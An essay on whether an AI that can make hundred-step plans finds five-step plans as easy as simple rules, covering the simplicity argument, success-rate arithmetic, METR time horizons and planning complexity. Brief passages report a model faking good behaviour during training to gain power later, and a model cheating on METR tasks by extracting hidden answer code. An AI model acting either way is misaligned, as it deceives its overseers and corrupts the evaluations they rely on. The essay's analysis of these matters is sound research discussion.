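# Are short plans as easy as simple rules for an AI agent that can make long plans?

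## The claim and the argument it answers

An agent, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, can choose its next action by applying a rule that ties the situation to an action, or by working out where different courses of action would lead and taking the one that ends best. The matching theories of right action in moral philosophy are deontology, according to which some acts are right or wrong whatever their consequences, and consequentialism, according to which the right act is the one with the best consequences. Writers on AI safety have borrowed both words to describe how an AI system picks its actions, because many of them expect a system that reasons from consequences to be more dangerous than one that follows rules.

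In January 2024 a user called quetzal_rainbow posted a short note, *There is no sharp boundary between deontology and consequentialism*, on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the theoretical debate about AI risk. In one sentence of the note, quetzal_rainbow claimed that an AI system that can design hundred-step plans with some real chance of working could run five-step plans as easily as if they were simple rules. The author meant the note as something to link to in later discussions, and gave no proof or measurement. If the claim is true, one reason for expecting AI systems to turn out as rule-followers becomes much weaker.

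### Plans, steps and rules

A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent chooses because of where it expects the whole sequence to lead, and a step is one action in the plan. For example, a plan to fix a dripping kitchen tap has five steps: close the valve under the sink, unscrew the handle, swap the worn washer, screw the handle back on, and reopen the valve. Closing the valve doesn't fix the washer. It is useful only because the later steps would flood the kitchen if the valve were open. Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order. Execution is carrying out steps that the agent, or someone else, has already decided on. A heuristic, or simple rule, maps a situation to an action without comparing possible futures, such as "if the tap drips, turn the handle tighter."

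The number of steps in a plan depends on who is describing it. "Swap the washer" is one step to a plumber but six or seven to someone who has never held a spanner. In a plan for refurbishing a whole house, "fix the tap" might be a single line. So "a five-step plan" means little unless we know how much work goes into each step.

A plan's length also doesn't show how far off its goal is. A homeowner who closes the valve and phones a plumber has the same two-step plan whether she wants a dry floor tonight or sound joists so that her children can sell the house in thirty years. Conversely, a plumber might take a hundred steps to get a boiler running by the evening.

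This matters because much of the worry about AI concerns distant goals, which need not involve long plans. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith discusses models that would fake good behaviour during training to get power later. On any given day, such a model's plan could be very short: give the answer that the trainers reward, and wait. The reasoning behind the plan may be longer, since the model has to work out why reward is useful to it and when to stop cooperating.

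Most current tests of AI planning use language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token takes one forward pass, a single run of the network that allows a fixed number of operations in sequence. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. If a problem needs more work in sequence than one pass allows, the model has to spread the work over many tokens.

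The distinction between heuristics and planning only loosely matches the one between a single forward pass and a chain of thought. A model with a question about the tap in front of it could write a three-paragraph chain of thought that only recites a rule. It could also, in principle, compare a few possible futures within a single forward pass.

### The argument from simplicity

The argument that quetzal_rainbow set out to answer goes like this:

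1. Reasoning about consequences is more complex than following deontological rules.
2. Neural networks have "some kind of simplicity bias", which is to say that training tends to find functions that are simple in some measurable sense.
3. Therefore neural networks will learn something like deontological rules and "won't be scary consequentialists".

The author had come across this reasoning several times but names nobody who holds it, so the wording is an opponent's, and a defender might well put it more carefully.

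An agent that ranks actions purely by their results is "scary" because it will take any action whose result ranks high enough. For example, if it ranks actions only by whether they stop a drip, it could shut off the water to the whole street. A rule such as "never touch the neighbours' supply" removes that option before the agent compares any actions, which is why a rule-following AI sounds reassuring.

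Researchers already disagreed about how capable a system could become on rules and patterns alone. In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on AI risk, debated a similar question in writing. Ngo suggested that systems trained mainly to predict would by default lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky described GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as an interaction between "tons of memorized shallow patterns", and suspected that adding more layers would not by itself turn such a system into a general intelligence. He allowed that a shallow mind with enough memory and search might prove one very hard theorem, but he was not sure. Ngo expected a large gap between human-level intelligence and the level at which an AI would decide to take over the world, while Yudkowsky expected a much smaller one.

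The simplicity argument assumes that a task can be done in many different ways, and the essay *A case for AI alignment being difficult* gives a reason to doubt this. Its example of a problem that requires no reasoning about consequences is multiplying large numbers. But people judge a sink repair by whether the sink is fixed, and a system that effectively pursues that result is more likely to pass the test, at least beyond some level of capability. A bias towards simplicity can only favour a rule that does the job, so where no simple rule does, the second premise doesn't support the conclusion.

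The word "simple" is also a problem. Carlsmith complains that discussions of this kind are "often problematically vague" about what simplicity is and how training is supposed to select for it, and the three-part argument is open to the same complaint. If "more complex" in the first premise means "takes more work to run", while "simplicity" in the second means "takes less to specify", both premises could be true and the conclusion would still not follow.

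Even a network that follows rules might not be safe. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that advanced systems governed by standard versions of deontology "need not be especially safe", and that an AI can act morally without acting safely, or safely without acting morally. He assumes for the sake of argument that developers can give an AI whatever moral principles they like. The simplicity argument can't rely on that assumption, because it supports only the claim that the rules will be simple, and a simple rule need not be a moral one. D'Alessandro gives the example of an AI that values making paperclips above all else and always acts accordingly, which has rules that guide its actions but no claim to morality.

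### The blurred boundary

Neither of those weaknesses is the one that quetzal_rainbow goes after. The first reply in the note is that rules and reasoning from consequences run into each other. Consider the instruction to give every outcome a utility (a number for how good it is) and to take the action with the highest expected utility. That instruction is itself a rule. Where *a* is an action and *o* an outcome, the agent should pick the *a* that maximises

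EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

which is the utility of each possible outcome, times its probability given the action, added up over all outcomes. On paper this is shorter than most lists of commandments. Running it is another matter, since the sum covers everything that might happen.

The distinction also blurs in the other direction. Someone who thinks that she is bad at judging outcomes and that most of her decisions matter little may conclude that she should stick to reliable rules of thumb, in which case she has chosen her rules by their consequences.

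Other writers have made similar arguments. The essay *Deontology and virtue ethics as "effective theories" of consequentialist ethics* treats moral rules as good approximations for agents with limited computing power. It argues that the effects of applying a rule many times are easier to work out and check than the effects of a single act. The essay compares this to aiming a gun with a pocket calculator, where Newton's mechanics would work but a calculation from quantum theory would fail horribly. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Requesting clarification on the metaethics*, you can get a deontology by working out in advance the best actions for 90% of common situations and calling the results rules.

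*Deontology for Consequentialists* describes a trick for going the other way, from rules to a goal, called the "consequentialist doppelganger". You take any theory made of rules, ask what the world would look like if you followed it, and declare that result to be the goal. The new theory approves and forbids exactly the same acts as the old one. Ngo, whose forum name is ricraz, writes in *ricraz's Shortform* of "a gradual spectrum" from heuristic to agent, in which low-level heuristics may combine into something that pursues goals.

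I̶t̶ is easy to get too much out of this.

A commenter under the "effective theories" essay, drawing on the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, points out that if one can rewrite every theory as consequentialist, the label stops meaning much. The doppelganger agrees with its original on every verdict, but how an agent reaches a verdict also matters, as becomes clear when circumstances change. The 90% recipe comes with the caveat that its rules work until the agent meets the other 10%, or until the world changes so much that the 90% becomes 50 or even 20. Someone with the rule "turn the handle tighter" will keep tightening a new kind of tap that has no washer to squeeze, while someone who plans has at least a chance of noticing that tightening no longer helps.

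So the first reply establishes less than it seems to. "Maximise expected utility" is a rule in the broad sense but not a heuristic, because following it means comparing possible futures. The reply shows that the simplicity argument can't rest on the word "rule" alone, but it leaves open whether planning is as simple as a heuristic.

In a comment, Richard Kennaway objected to the first reply. He said deontology and consequentialism are "different aspects of the same problem of how to decide what to do" and do not blend into each other at all. He quoted Yudkowsky's advice to go three-quarters of the way from deontology to utilitarianism (the best-known form of consequentialism) and stay there "at least until you have become a god". quetzal_rainbow answered that the advice is about humans, and that "superintelligence is closer to god here".

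That is a fair answer to the quotation, since Yudkowsky does seem to have humans in mind. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* quotes him as trying, "as a human", to abide by the prohibitions that people have made to live in peace. But the answer does not address Kennaway's main point. If pursuing consequences and following rules are aspects of one problem, a single agent can do both, with consequences determining its goals and rules governing most of what it does from hour to hour. Asking which of the two a network will learn would then be slightly the wrong question.

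### A hundred steps and five

The second reply makes the claim about plans. In it, quetzal_rainbow objects that the simplicity argument relies on an absolute notion of simplicity, in which rules are simple and plans are complex. What counts as simple depends on who is doing it. For example, a contractor who can organise the building of a house does not see fixing a dripping tap as a planning problem.

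The hundred-step plans need only a "non-negligible" chance of success, which could be quite low. The agent *designs* the long plans but *operates* the short ones "as easily as if they were simple heuristics from our perspective", so the sentence moves from planning to something that sounds more like execution.

Those last three words are ambiguous. They could mean that a five-step plan takes such an agent no more effort than a simple heuristic takes a person, or that, as far as we can tell, the agent's five-step plans take it no more effort than its own heuristics do. The first reading is more natural, but only the second would weaken the simplicity argument, because any bias in training acts on the different ways the same network could do the task, not on the difference between its plans and a human's rules of thumb. The contractor may fix a tap with less thought than a novice needs to tighten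 the handle, and still find tightening the handle easier than fixing the tap.

The claim is also about superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, so results on present models bear on it only indirectly. A current model that does badly on five-step plans doesn't refute the claim unless it can make long ones. If a model does well on five-step plans, a defender of the simplicity argument can reply that it memorized those particular plans. Present models are more useful for showing whether the gap between short plans and simple rules narrows as models improve.

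### What "as easily" could mean

It could mean *as reliably*, in which case the five-step repair would have to succeed about as often as the single turn of the handle. Some chance of success over a hundred steps is evidence about this, but its strength depends on how errors build up and whether the agent can catch them.

It could also mean *with as little computation*. The contractor might repair every tap but take five minutes at each one to work out what to do. Similarly, a reasoning model might produce a long chain of thought before a short action.

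"As easy" could also mean *as readily learned in training*. The reply addresses the original argument directly only on this reading, because that argument is about what training will find. An agent that can plan a hundred steps already knows how to plan, so it may need to learn very little more to plan five. Carlsmith makes a similar point about goals. He focuses on how much complexity a goal adds once the model has a good picture of the world, and he suspects the addition is tiny. He also allows that the reasoning a schemer needs might take additional parameters, not just more time to run.

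A defender of the simplicity argument can answer that the bias acts earlier in training, before the network has any planning machinery to reuse. Whether this answer works depends on whether training can produce an agent that handles hundred-step plans without first building that machinery. If it cannot, the answer does not apply to the systems quetzal_rainbow has in mind.

An agent could pass under one of these readings and fail under another. The schoolbook method for multiplying large numbers fits on a page and doesn't involve comparing possible futures, but it takes hundreds of small operations and people often make mistakes. A plumber's routine for the tap is quick and rarely goes wrong, but it took her years to learn.

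## What success on long plans implies about success on short ones

An agent that sometimes gets through a hundred steps can't be making many mistakes per step, so it ought to do well on five. That is the case for reading "as easily" as "as reliably", and in its simplest form it needs one line of arithmetic. Suppose that every step succeeds with the same probability *p* (the step accuracy), that the steps succeed or fail independently of one another, and that a single failed step ruins the plan. Then the agent completes a plan of *n* steps with probability

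S(*n*) = *p*ⁿ

quetzal_rainbow asked only for a "non-negligible" chance of success at a hundred steps. Call it 5%. Then *p* is the hundredth root of 0.05, about 0.970, and five steps succeed with probability 0.970⁵, or about 86%. If the agent completes half of its hundred-step plans, *p* is about 0.993 and it completes about 97% of its five-step plans. There is a shortcut: five is a twentieth of a hundred, so the short success rate is the twentieth root of the long one, and twentieth roots pull even tiny numbers up a long way. An agent with one chance in a million of finishing a hundred steps would still finish five about half the time.

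Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*:

H_s = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

With *p* at 0.970, the formula gives about 23 steps at 50% success and 7 steps at 80%. At 99% it gives a third of a step, so the agent can't do even one step that reliably. The length at 50% success rises to 69 steps with *p* at 0.99 and 693 with *p* at 0.999. Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that small gains in step accuracy produce large gains in length. The argument from long plans to short ones reverses this inference, with length as evidence of step accuracy.

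Whether 86% counts as "as reliable as a simple rule" is another matter. A rule that takes one step goes wrong 3% of the time in this model and the five-step plan 14% of the time, nearly five times as often. Better step accuracy doesn't remove that ratio, which only gets closer to five. What shrinks is the absolute gap. To get the five-step failure rate down to 1%, the agent needs a step accuracy of about 0.998, and at that level it would finish 82% of its hundred-step plans, which is a good deal more than a non-negligible share. (The comparison is also a little unfair to planning, since an agent can carry out a rule perfectly and still get nowhere. Tightening the handle doesn't mend a worn washer.)

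### Where the arithmetic gives way

Steps differ in difficulty, and allowing for this strengthens the claim. Suppose a hundred-step plan has ninety-nine steps that never fail and one that succeeds 5% of the time. If the plan is cut into twenty pieces of five steps, nineteen pieces always work and one nearly always fails, so the average piece succeeds about 95% of the time, compared with 86% in the simple model. More generally, the success rates of the twenty pieces, each measured given that the earlier pieces succeeded, must multiply to 5%, and the average of twenty numbers with a fixed product is lowest when they are all equal. For five-step plans cut out of the long plan itself, 86% is therefore the lowest the average can be, though a particular piece can have a lower success rate.

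Step accuracy can also change over the course of a plan. Sinha and colleagues found that it falls as a language model's own errors build up in the preceding text, though they did not see this in reasoning models. If accuracy falls with length, the first five steps are more accurate than the average step, which again favours the short plan. The short plan does worse than the formula predicts if accuracy rises instead.

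The assumption that steps fail independently is harder to give up. Someone who replaces a washer when the pipe joint is leaking can do all five steps of the repair perfectly without stopping the leak, because one misreading of the problem made every step useless. If all of an agent's failures came from such misreadings, and short problems were as easy to misread as long ones, an agent that succeeded on 5% of hundred-step plans would also succeed on only 5% of five-step plans. That is an extreme case, but planning seems more prone to this kind of failure than execution, because an agent may choose its basic approach only once.

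In the model, any error also makes the whole plan fail. In practice, a person who turns the valve the wrong way sees the water still running and turns it back. An agent that notices each failed step and can retry it once needs only about 83% accuracy per try to reach a success rate of 0.970 per step. Without retries, the same agent would complete a five-step job about 39% of the time. Success on long plans depends partly on correcting mistakes, and it carries over to short plans only where the agent can see its mistakes and has time to undo them.

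Better recovery from mistakes seems to account for some of the progress in AI agents. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read samples of failed runs by two OpenAI models, a version of GPT-4 and the later o1. They attributed 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures to repeating actions that had already failed, but only 2 of o1's 32.

Predicting success on short plans from success on long ones assumes that both come from the same kinds of work, and this assumption causes the largest errors when it is false. An agent might have a step accuracy of 0.999 in 60% of domains and zero in the rest. It would complete about 54% of hundred-step plans (0.6 × 0.999¹⁰⁰). From that 54%, the simple formula predicts 97% success at five steps, but the agent would succeed only about 60% of the time (0.6 × 0.999⁵). Shortening the plans hardly helps because most of the failures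 occur in domains where the agent fails at any length.

A contractor who can organise the building of a house can also handle the tap, since plumbing is part of building, but he may not be able to book a flight with two changes. quetzal_rainbow's sentence doesn't specify how many domains the hundred-step plans come from. In the 60% of domains where the agent plans well, it finishes 99.5% of its five-step plans, which is close to what the claim requires. Across all domains, it fails at two in five of them.

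### METR's time horizons

The most-used data on how AI success varies with task length come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa and colleagues, who did the work there, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software. In one of the short ones, the model picks out which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Among the long ones is speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes eight hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran each AI agent about eight times per task, and scored every run as a success or a failure. To each agent's results they fitted the curve

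P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate. With natural logarithms, that length is *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/β.

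If an agent fails at a constant rate per minute, the horizon formula puts its 80% horizon at ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, of its 50% horizon, however good the agent is. That is a roughly threefold drop. Kwa and colleagues found a larger one, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

The table below shows this for four models. The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. The last two columns are calculated from the first two. The final column gives the success rate on METR's type of curve at a twentieth of the 50% horizon, because five steps are a twentieth of a hundred. If the failure rate were constant, this column would be 97% in every row.

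| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | Success at 1/20 of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min | 85% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5 h 9 min | at most 93% |

Claude Opus 4.5 completes half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but on the fitted curve it still fails about 15% of those that take 15 minutes, which is about four times as many failures as a constant rate predicts. The gap between fitted and predicted failures does not shrink steadily from one model to the next, but this comparison covers only four models, and METR measured Mythos on a revised set of tasks.

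Claude 3.7 Sonnet completes a quarter-hour task 80% of the time, and Mythos would complete it roughly 95% of the time, if one ignores the change of tasks. So reliability on a fixed short task does improve as horizons grow, but more slowly than *p*ⁿ implies.

Later figures are harder to use. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, and it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. This is a problem for any argument from long plans to short ones, because an agent that finds the answer this way has done a short task instead of a long one. If METR counts such a run as a success, the measured horizon goes up without any evidence of a long plan.

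### Ord's half-life and the replies to it

The idea of a constant failure rate for AI agents comes from the Oxford researcher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, without dividing the task into steps. The chance of success at a task of length *t* is then (½) to the power *t*/*h*, where *h*, the 50% horizon, works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. The chance of success at an hour-long task is the same whether the task is treated as one piece, six or sixty.

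Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted Kwa and colleagues' data roughly as well as their two-parameter curve. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. In his model, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, which is about four minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

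People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Under a constant failure rate, that would mean about 6% success at twelve hours, but they were still above 20%. Perhaps people are better at repairing earlier errors. Ord also pointed out that the human curve pools people of different ability. Even if each person failed at a constant rate, the pooled curve would fall more slowly than under any single constant rate, because the most able people account for more of the successes as tasks get longer. A footnote extends this to AI agents, whose curve pools easy and hard tasks, as in the 60% example but with less extreme numbers.

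In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis that had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the timescale (it is no longer a success rate) and *k* sets the shape. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Estimates of *k* cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, and the figure for people is about 0.37. Ord concludes that agents do better than his old model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

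A Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6 weakens the claim about plans. On that curve, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time at full length would succeed about 61% of the time at a twentieth of that length, not the 86% that a constant failure rate would give. The Weibull curve and METR's curve also disagree widely at the reliability one expects of a simple rule, with the Weibull's 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. Ord says the data can't settle which curve is right, though he mildly prefers the Weibull.

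Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a falling failure rate in horizon curves of this kind can't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task. If METR's curve has β at or below 1, a mix of tasks with different constant failure rates can reproduce it exactly, and so can a mix of tasks in which the failure rate rises. The same is true of a Weibull curve with *k* at or below 1.

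Zhao avoids this problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. Suppose a task of length *t* has a constant failure rate λ, so that one run succeeds with probability e^(−λ*t*). Two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λ*t*), which is also the chance of succeeding once at an equally hard task twice as long. This equality holds for every λ, so it still holds when averaged over easy and hard tasks, provided that long tasks have the same mix of failure rates as short ones. If failure rates are constant within tasks, agents should therefore succeed on both of two runs at a given length as often as they succeed on one run at double the length. Double successes should be rarer than that if the rates fall as a task goes on, and more common if they rise.

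In METR's data, failure rates that rise within a task tend to be more common than ones that fall. In the first public release, estimates from runs launched at different times point to a rising rate for each of the five strongest models, and no model in either release clearly shows a falling rate. The evidence is weaker in the second release, where the same check works for only five of the ten strongest models and points to a rising rate in three. An analysis limited to tasks with measured rather than estimated human completion times gives no clear result for any of the ten.

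It would be unwise to rely heavily on this. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and code, though Zhao reports having checked their work. The paper also depends on assumptions that can't be tested with METR's data, including that a short task behaves like the start of a long one.

Simpler evidence points the same way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Zhao reports that they found a system's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Much of the failure seems to depend on which system attempts which task, and comparatively little on bad luck during a run.

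If agents fail at short tasks mainly because the pool includes tasks they can't do at any length, then an agent with a record of long successes at one kind of work should be very reliable at short pieces of that work, which supports the claim. But the same record would be much weaker evidence about short tasks of another kind, which counts against the claim.

### Human time is not a count of steps

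All these curves measure length in human time, but the claim is about steps. A person may need an hour to sort a thousand screws by size, which takes a thousand easy steps, or an hour to see why a proof fails, which may take one hard step. Kwa and colleagues say that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for AI models.

How long a task takes also depends on who does it, just as "swap the washer" was one step for the plumber and six or seven for the novice. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of METR's own code to fix the same issues. The AI agents' success rates matched the rates predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times.

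The difficulty of a task for an AI agent doesn't rise steadily with the time it takes a person either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data without assuming a straight line, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A half-hour task is not much harder for an agent than a three-minute one, but a five-hour task is much harder than both.

The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 25 and 27 minutes, are both in the flat stretch. If difficulty hardly changes there, a small difference in success rate shifts the horizon by many minutes, which could explain part of the gap between Opus 4.5's 27 minutes and the predicted 93. Shortening a half-hour task to five minutes would then also do little to raise the chance of success.

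METR's short tasks also differ in kind from its long ones. In the original suite, tasks under a minute are single-step questions written to test older models, while most of the longer ones come from a separate collection of software projects. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates where the two sets meet. This breaks the assumption that short and long tasks come from one population, and some of the apparent effect of length may be due to the tasks' different sources.

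### Short and long tasks in real work

Companies that use their own agents have begun to publish figures from daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. The longer tasks take about twice as long, so with a constant failure rate per hour of work, the success rate on the shorter ones would be the square root of 0.35, or 59%. In March the agents succeeded at 13% of the longer tasks, which predicts 36% for the shorter ones, but the estimate was 23%. Both predictions were too high. These are the company's internal estimates, and the bands are wide, but predictions from METR's data err in the same direction.

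Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of research task that agents can handle in practice. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which Naam thinks favors clear-cut work. Kwa and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in their own suite, where models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length.

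METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers AI research work. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models kept improving on tasks where a program can check the answer. But when METR had them design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument need not take long, so this may be a short task on which models with very long horizons in software still do worse than people.

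OpenAI's breakdown by type of work shows the same unevenness inside a single company. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. These types of task may also differ in length, but their success rates span 54 percentage points, while doubling a task's length lowered the success rate by 11 points.

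## The cost of finding a plan

An agent might get nearly all of its five-step plans right and still need a lot of computation to find each one. It can follow a rule after checking its situation once, but to find a plan it has to compare possible futures, and their number grows very quickly with the length of the plan.

### Searching a tree of actions

If an agent can choose among ten actions at every step, its possible futures form a tree that splits ten ways at each step. The number of actions available at each step is called the branching factor, *b*, and there are *b*ⁿ possible plans of *n* steps. With ten actions per step, there are 10⁵ (100,000) five-step plans and 10¹⁰⁰ hundred-step plans. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would get through the five-step plans in a ten-thousandth of a second. The hundred-step plans would take it 10⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is only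 about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so no agent can make hundred-step plans by trying every sequence. Searching backwards from the goal at the same time would still take far too long, because two fifty-step searches cover 2 × 10⁵⁰ sequences.

An agent that does make long plans must skip almost the whole tree of possible action sequences, perhaps by considering only the most promising actions at each step. Say that it can compare two million sequences for a hundred-step plan. Then it can consider only about 1.16 actions per step on average (the hundredth root of two million), so it usually considers just one. If it is equally selective on a five-step plan, it compares about two sequences. The number of sequences falls to its twentieth root, just as the chance of success rose to its twentieth root when the plan shrank from a hundred steps to five. For an agent of this kind, five-step plans take almost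 as little computation as rules.

But picking out the promising actions requires a heuristic, which itself takes computation. The average number of options per step can also hide hard stretches. A hundred-step plan with ten possible actions at six of the steps and only one at each of the others has a million possible sequences. If five of those six steps come in a row, that stretch alone has 100,000.

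### Breaking the plan into pieces

People who organise long projects mostly rely on subgoals. A contractor knows that a house needs foundations, walls, a roof and so on, and she works out each job separately instead of searching through sequences of a hundred actions. If a hundred-step plan splits into twenty known, independent subproblems of five steps each, she can search twenty small trees instead of one enormous one. At ten actions per step, that comes to 20 × 10⁵, or two million sequences. This is the same budget as before, but now she can consider all ten actions at every step.

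An agent that does nothing but plan this way must already be able to solve five-step problems. But it has to check 100,000 sequences to solve each one, while applying a rule takes one lookup. An agent that could plan only five steps would have to check just as many, so being able to make long plans doesn't make short ones any easier to find.

Two agents that need the same effort to find a hundred-step plan can differ 50,000-fold in the effort they need to find a five-step one. How well we can predict an agent's effort on short plans from its record on long ones depends on how it makes the long ones.

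Subgoals can have subgoals of their own. A contractor might plan the house as five phases, each phase as five jobs, and each job as five tasks. She makes one plan for the phases, five for the jobs and twenty-five for the tasks. Each plan takes a five-step search, and only the size of the steps differs between levels. The 31 searches produce a schedule of 125 tasks and cover about 3.1 million sequences in total.

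The calculation assumes that the pieces are independent, and often they aren't. Where the plumber runs the pipes affects where the electrician can run the cables. If each of the twenty pieces has ten workable solutions and the agent must choose a set that fits together, there are 10²⁰ combinations. The search is much smaller if each piece affects only the next one. The agent can then work through the pieces in order, keeping only the best way to reach each solution, and make just 1,900 comparisons (nineteen joins with 10 × 10 pairs each).

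The agent may also not know what the subgoals are. Suppose it has a shortlist of 100 possible milestones for each of the nineteen joins between pieces. A five-step search from each milestone, plus one from the start, makes 1,901 searches, or about 190 million sequences. That is about 95 times as many as with known subgoals, but still far fewer than the 10¹⁰⁰ in the full tree. With no shortlist, the agent has to search the full tree. Knowing where to put the milestones is therefore a large part of what an agent needs for long plans, and a five-step problem may not require that knowledge at all.

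### Long and easy, short and hard

The number of steps is a poor guide to how hard a plan is to find. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, the player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves: 31 for five disks, 127 for seven and 1,023 for ten. The solution follows a short recursive rule. To move *n* disks, move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target, and then move the *n* − 1 on top of it. If T(*n*) is the number of moves, then

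T(*n*) = 2 × T(*n* − 1) + 1

and with T(1) = 1 this gives 2ⁿ − 1.

A player can solve the puzzle without recursion by alternating two moves. She first shifts the smallest disk one peg in a fixed direction, wrapping around at the end of the row, and then makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. The direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. This is a heuristic in the strict sense, because she never compares possible sequences of moves, and it gets her through all 127 moves of a seven-disk tower. Solving the tower therefore doesn't show that someone planned ahead, which matters when researchers use the puzzle to test reasoning models.

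A short plan can still be hard to find. Suppose a contractor has 200 specialised jobs to fill and knows 1,000 firms, each of which can do some of the jobs. She wants five firms that can do all 200 between them. Her plan has only five steps, all phone calls, but there are about 8 trillion possible sets of five firms. If the firms' lists of jobs overlap in no particular pattern, she may have no method much better than going through the sets one by one. If someone gives her the right five names, though, she can check in minutes that those firms cover every job.

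Complexity theory is the study of how the work a problem requires grows with the problem's size. In its standard model of planning, the world is a list of yes-or-no facts, and each action needs some facts to hold and changes others. Deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Theorists widely believe that no fast method solves every case. With 30 facts there are about a billion possible situations, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them.

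Finding a plan is still hard when the agent only wants plans of at most *k* steps. With *k* as the parameter, the problem is W[2]-complete, and the hiring problem shows roughly what that means. For a fixed *k*, the contractor can always try every set of *k* firms, so the work grows as the number of firms to the power *k*. Theorists don't expect a general method that removes *k* from that exponent. For a five-step plan, increasing the number of available actions from ten to a thousand raises the number of possible sequences from 100,000 to 10¹⁵, which would take about eleven and a half days to check at a billion a second.

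These results are about the worst case, and many of the tasks an agent meets have a structure that makes them easier, often because people put it there. Manufacturers design taps so that a plumber can change a washer without taking out the sink, and architects use standard parts so that one choice doesn't affect all the others. An agent can also settle for less than the best plan. If the contractor keeps hiring whichever firm can do the most of the remaining jobs, she may end up with six or seven firms instead of five, but she will do almost no searching.

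The worst case is also weaker evidence against quetzal_rainbow's claim than it might seem. No agent can plan a hundred steps in every possible domain, so the claim can only be about domains where the agent's long plans have some chance of working. If those plans contain short problems as tangled as the hiring one, the agent has already solved them. But the results do show that having only five steps doesn't guarantee that a plan is easy to find.

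### How far ahead an agent has to look

An agent can also take a middle course between searching for a whole plan and following a rule. It looks a few steps ahead, takes one action and then looks ahead again. Its planning horizon is the number of steps it looks ahead each time.

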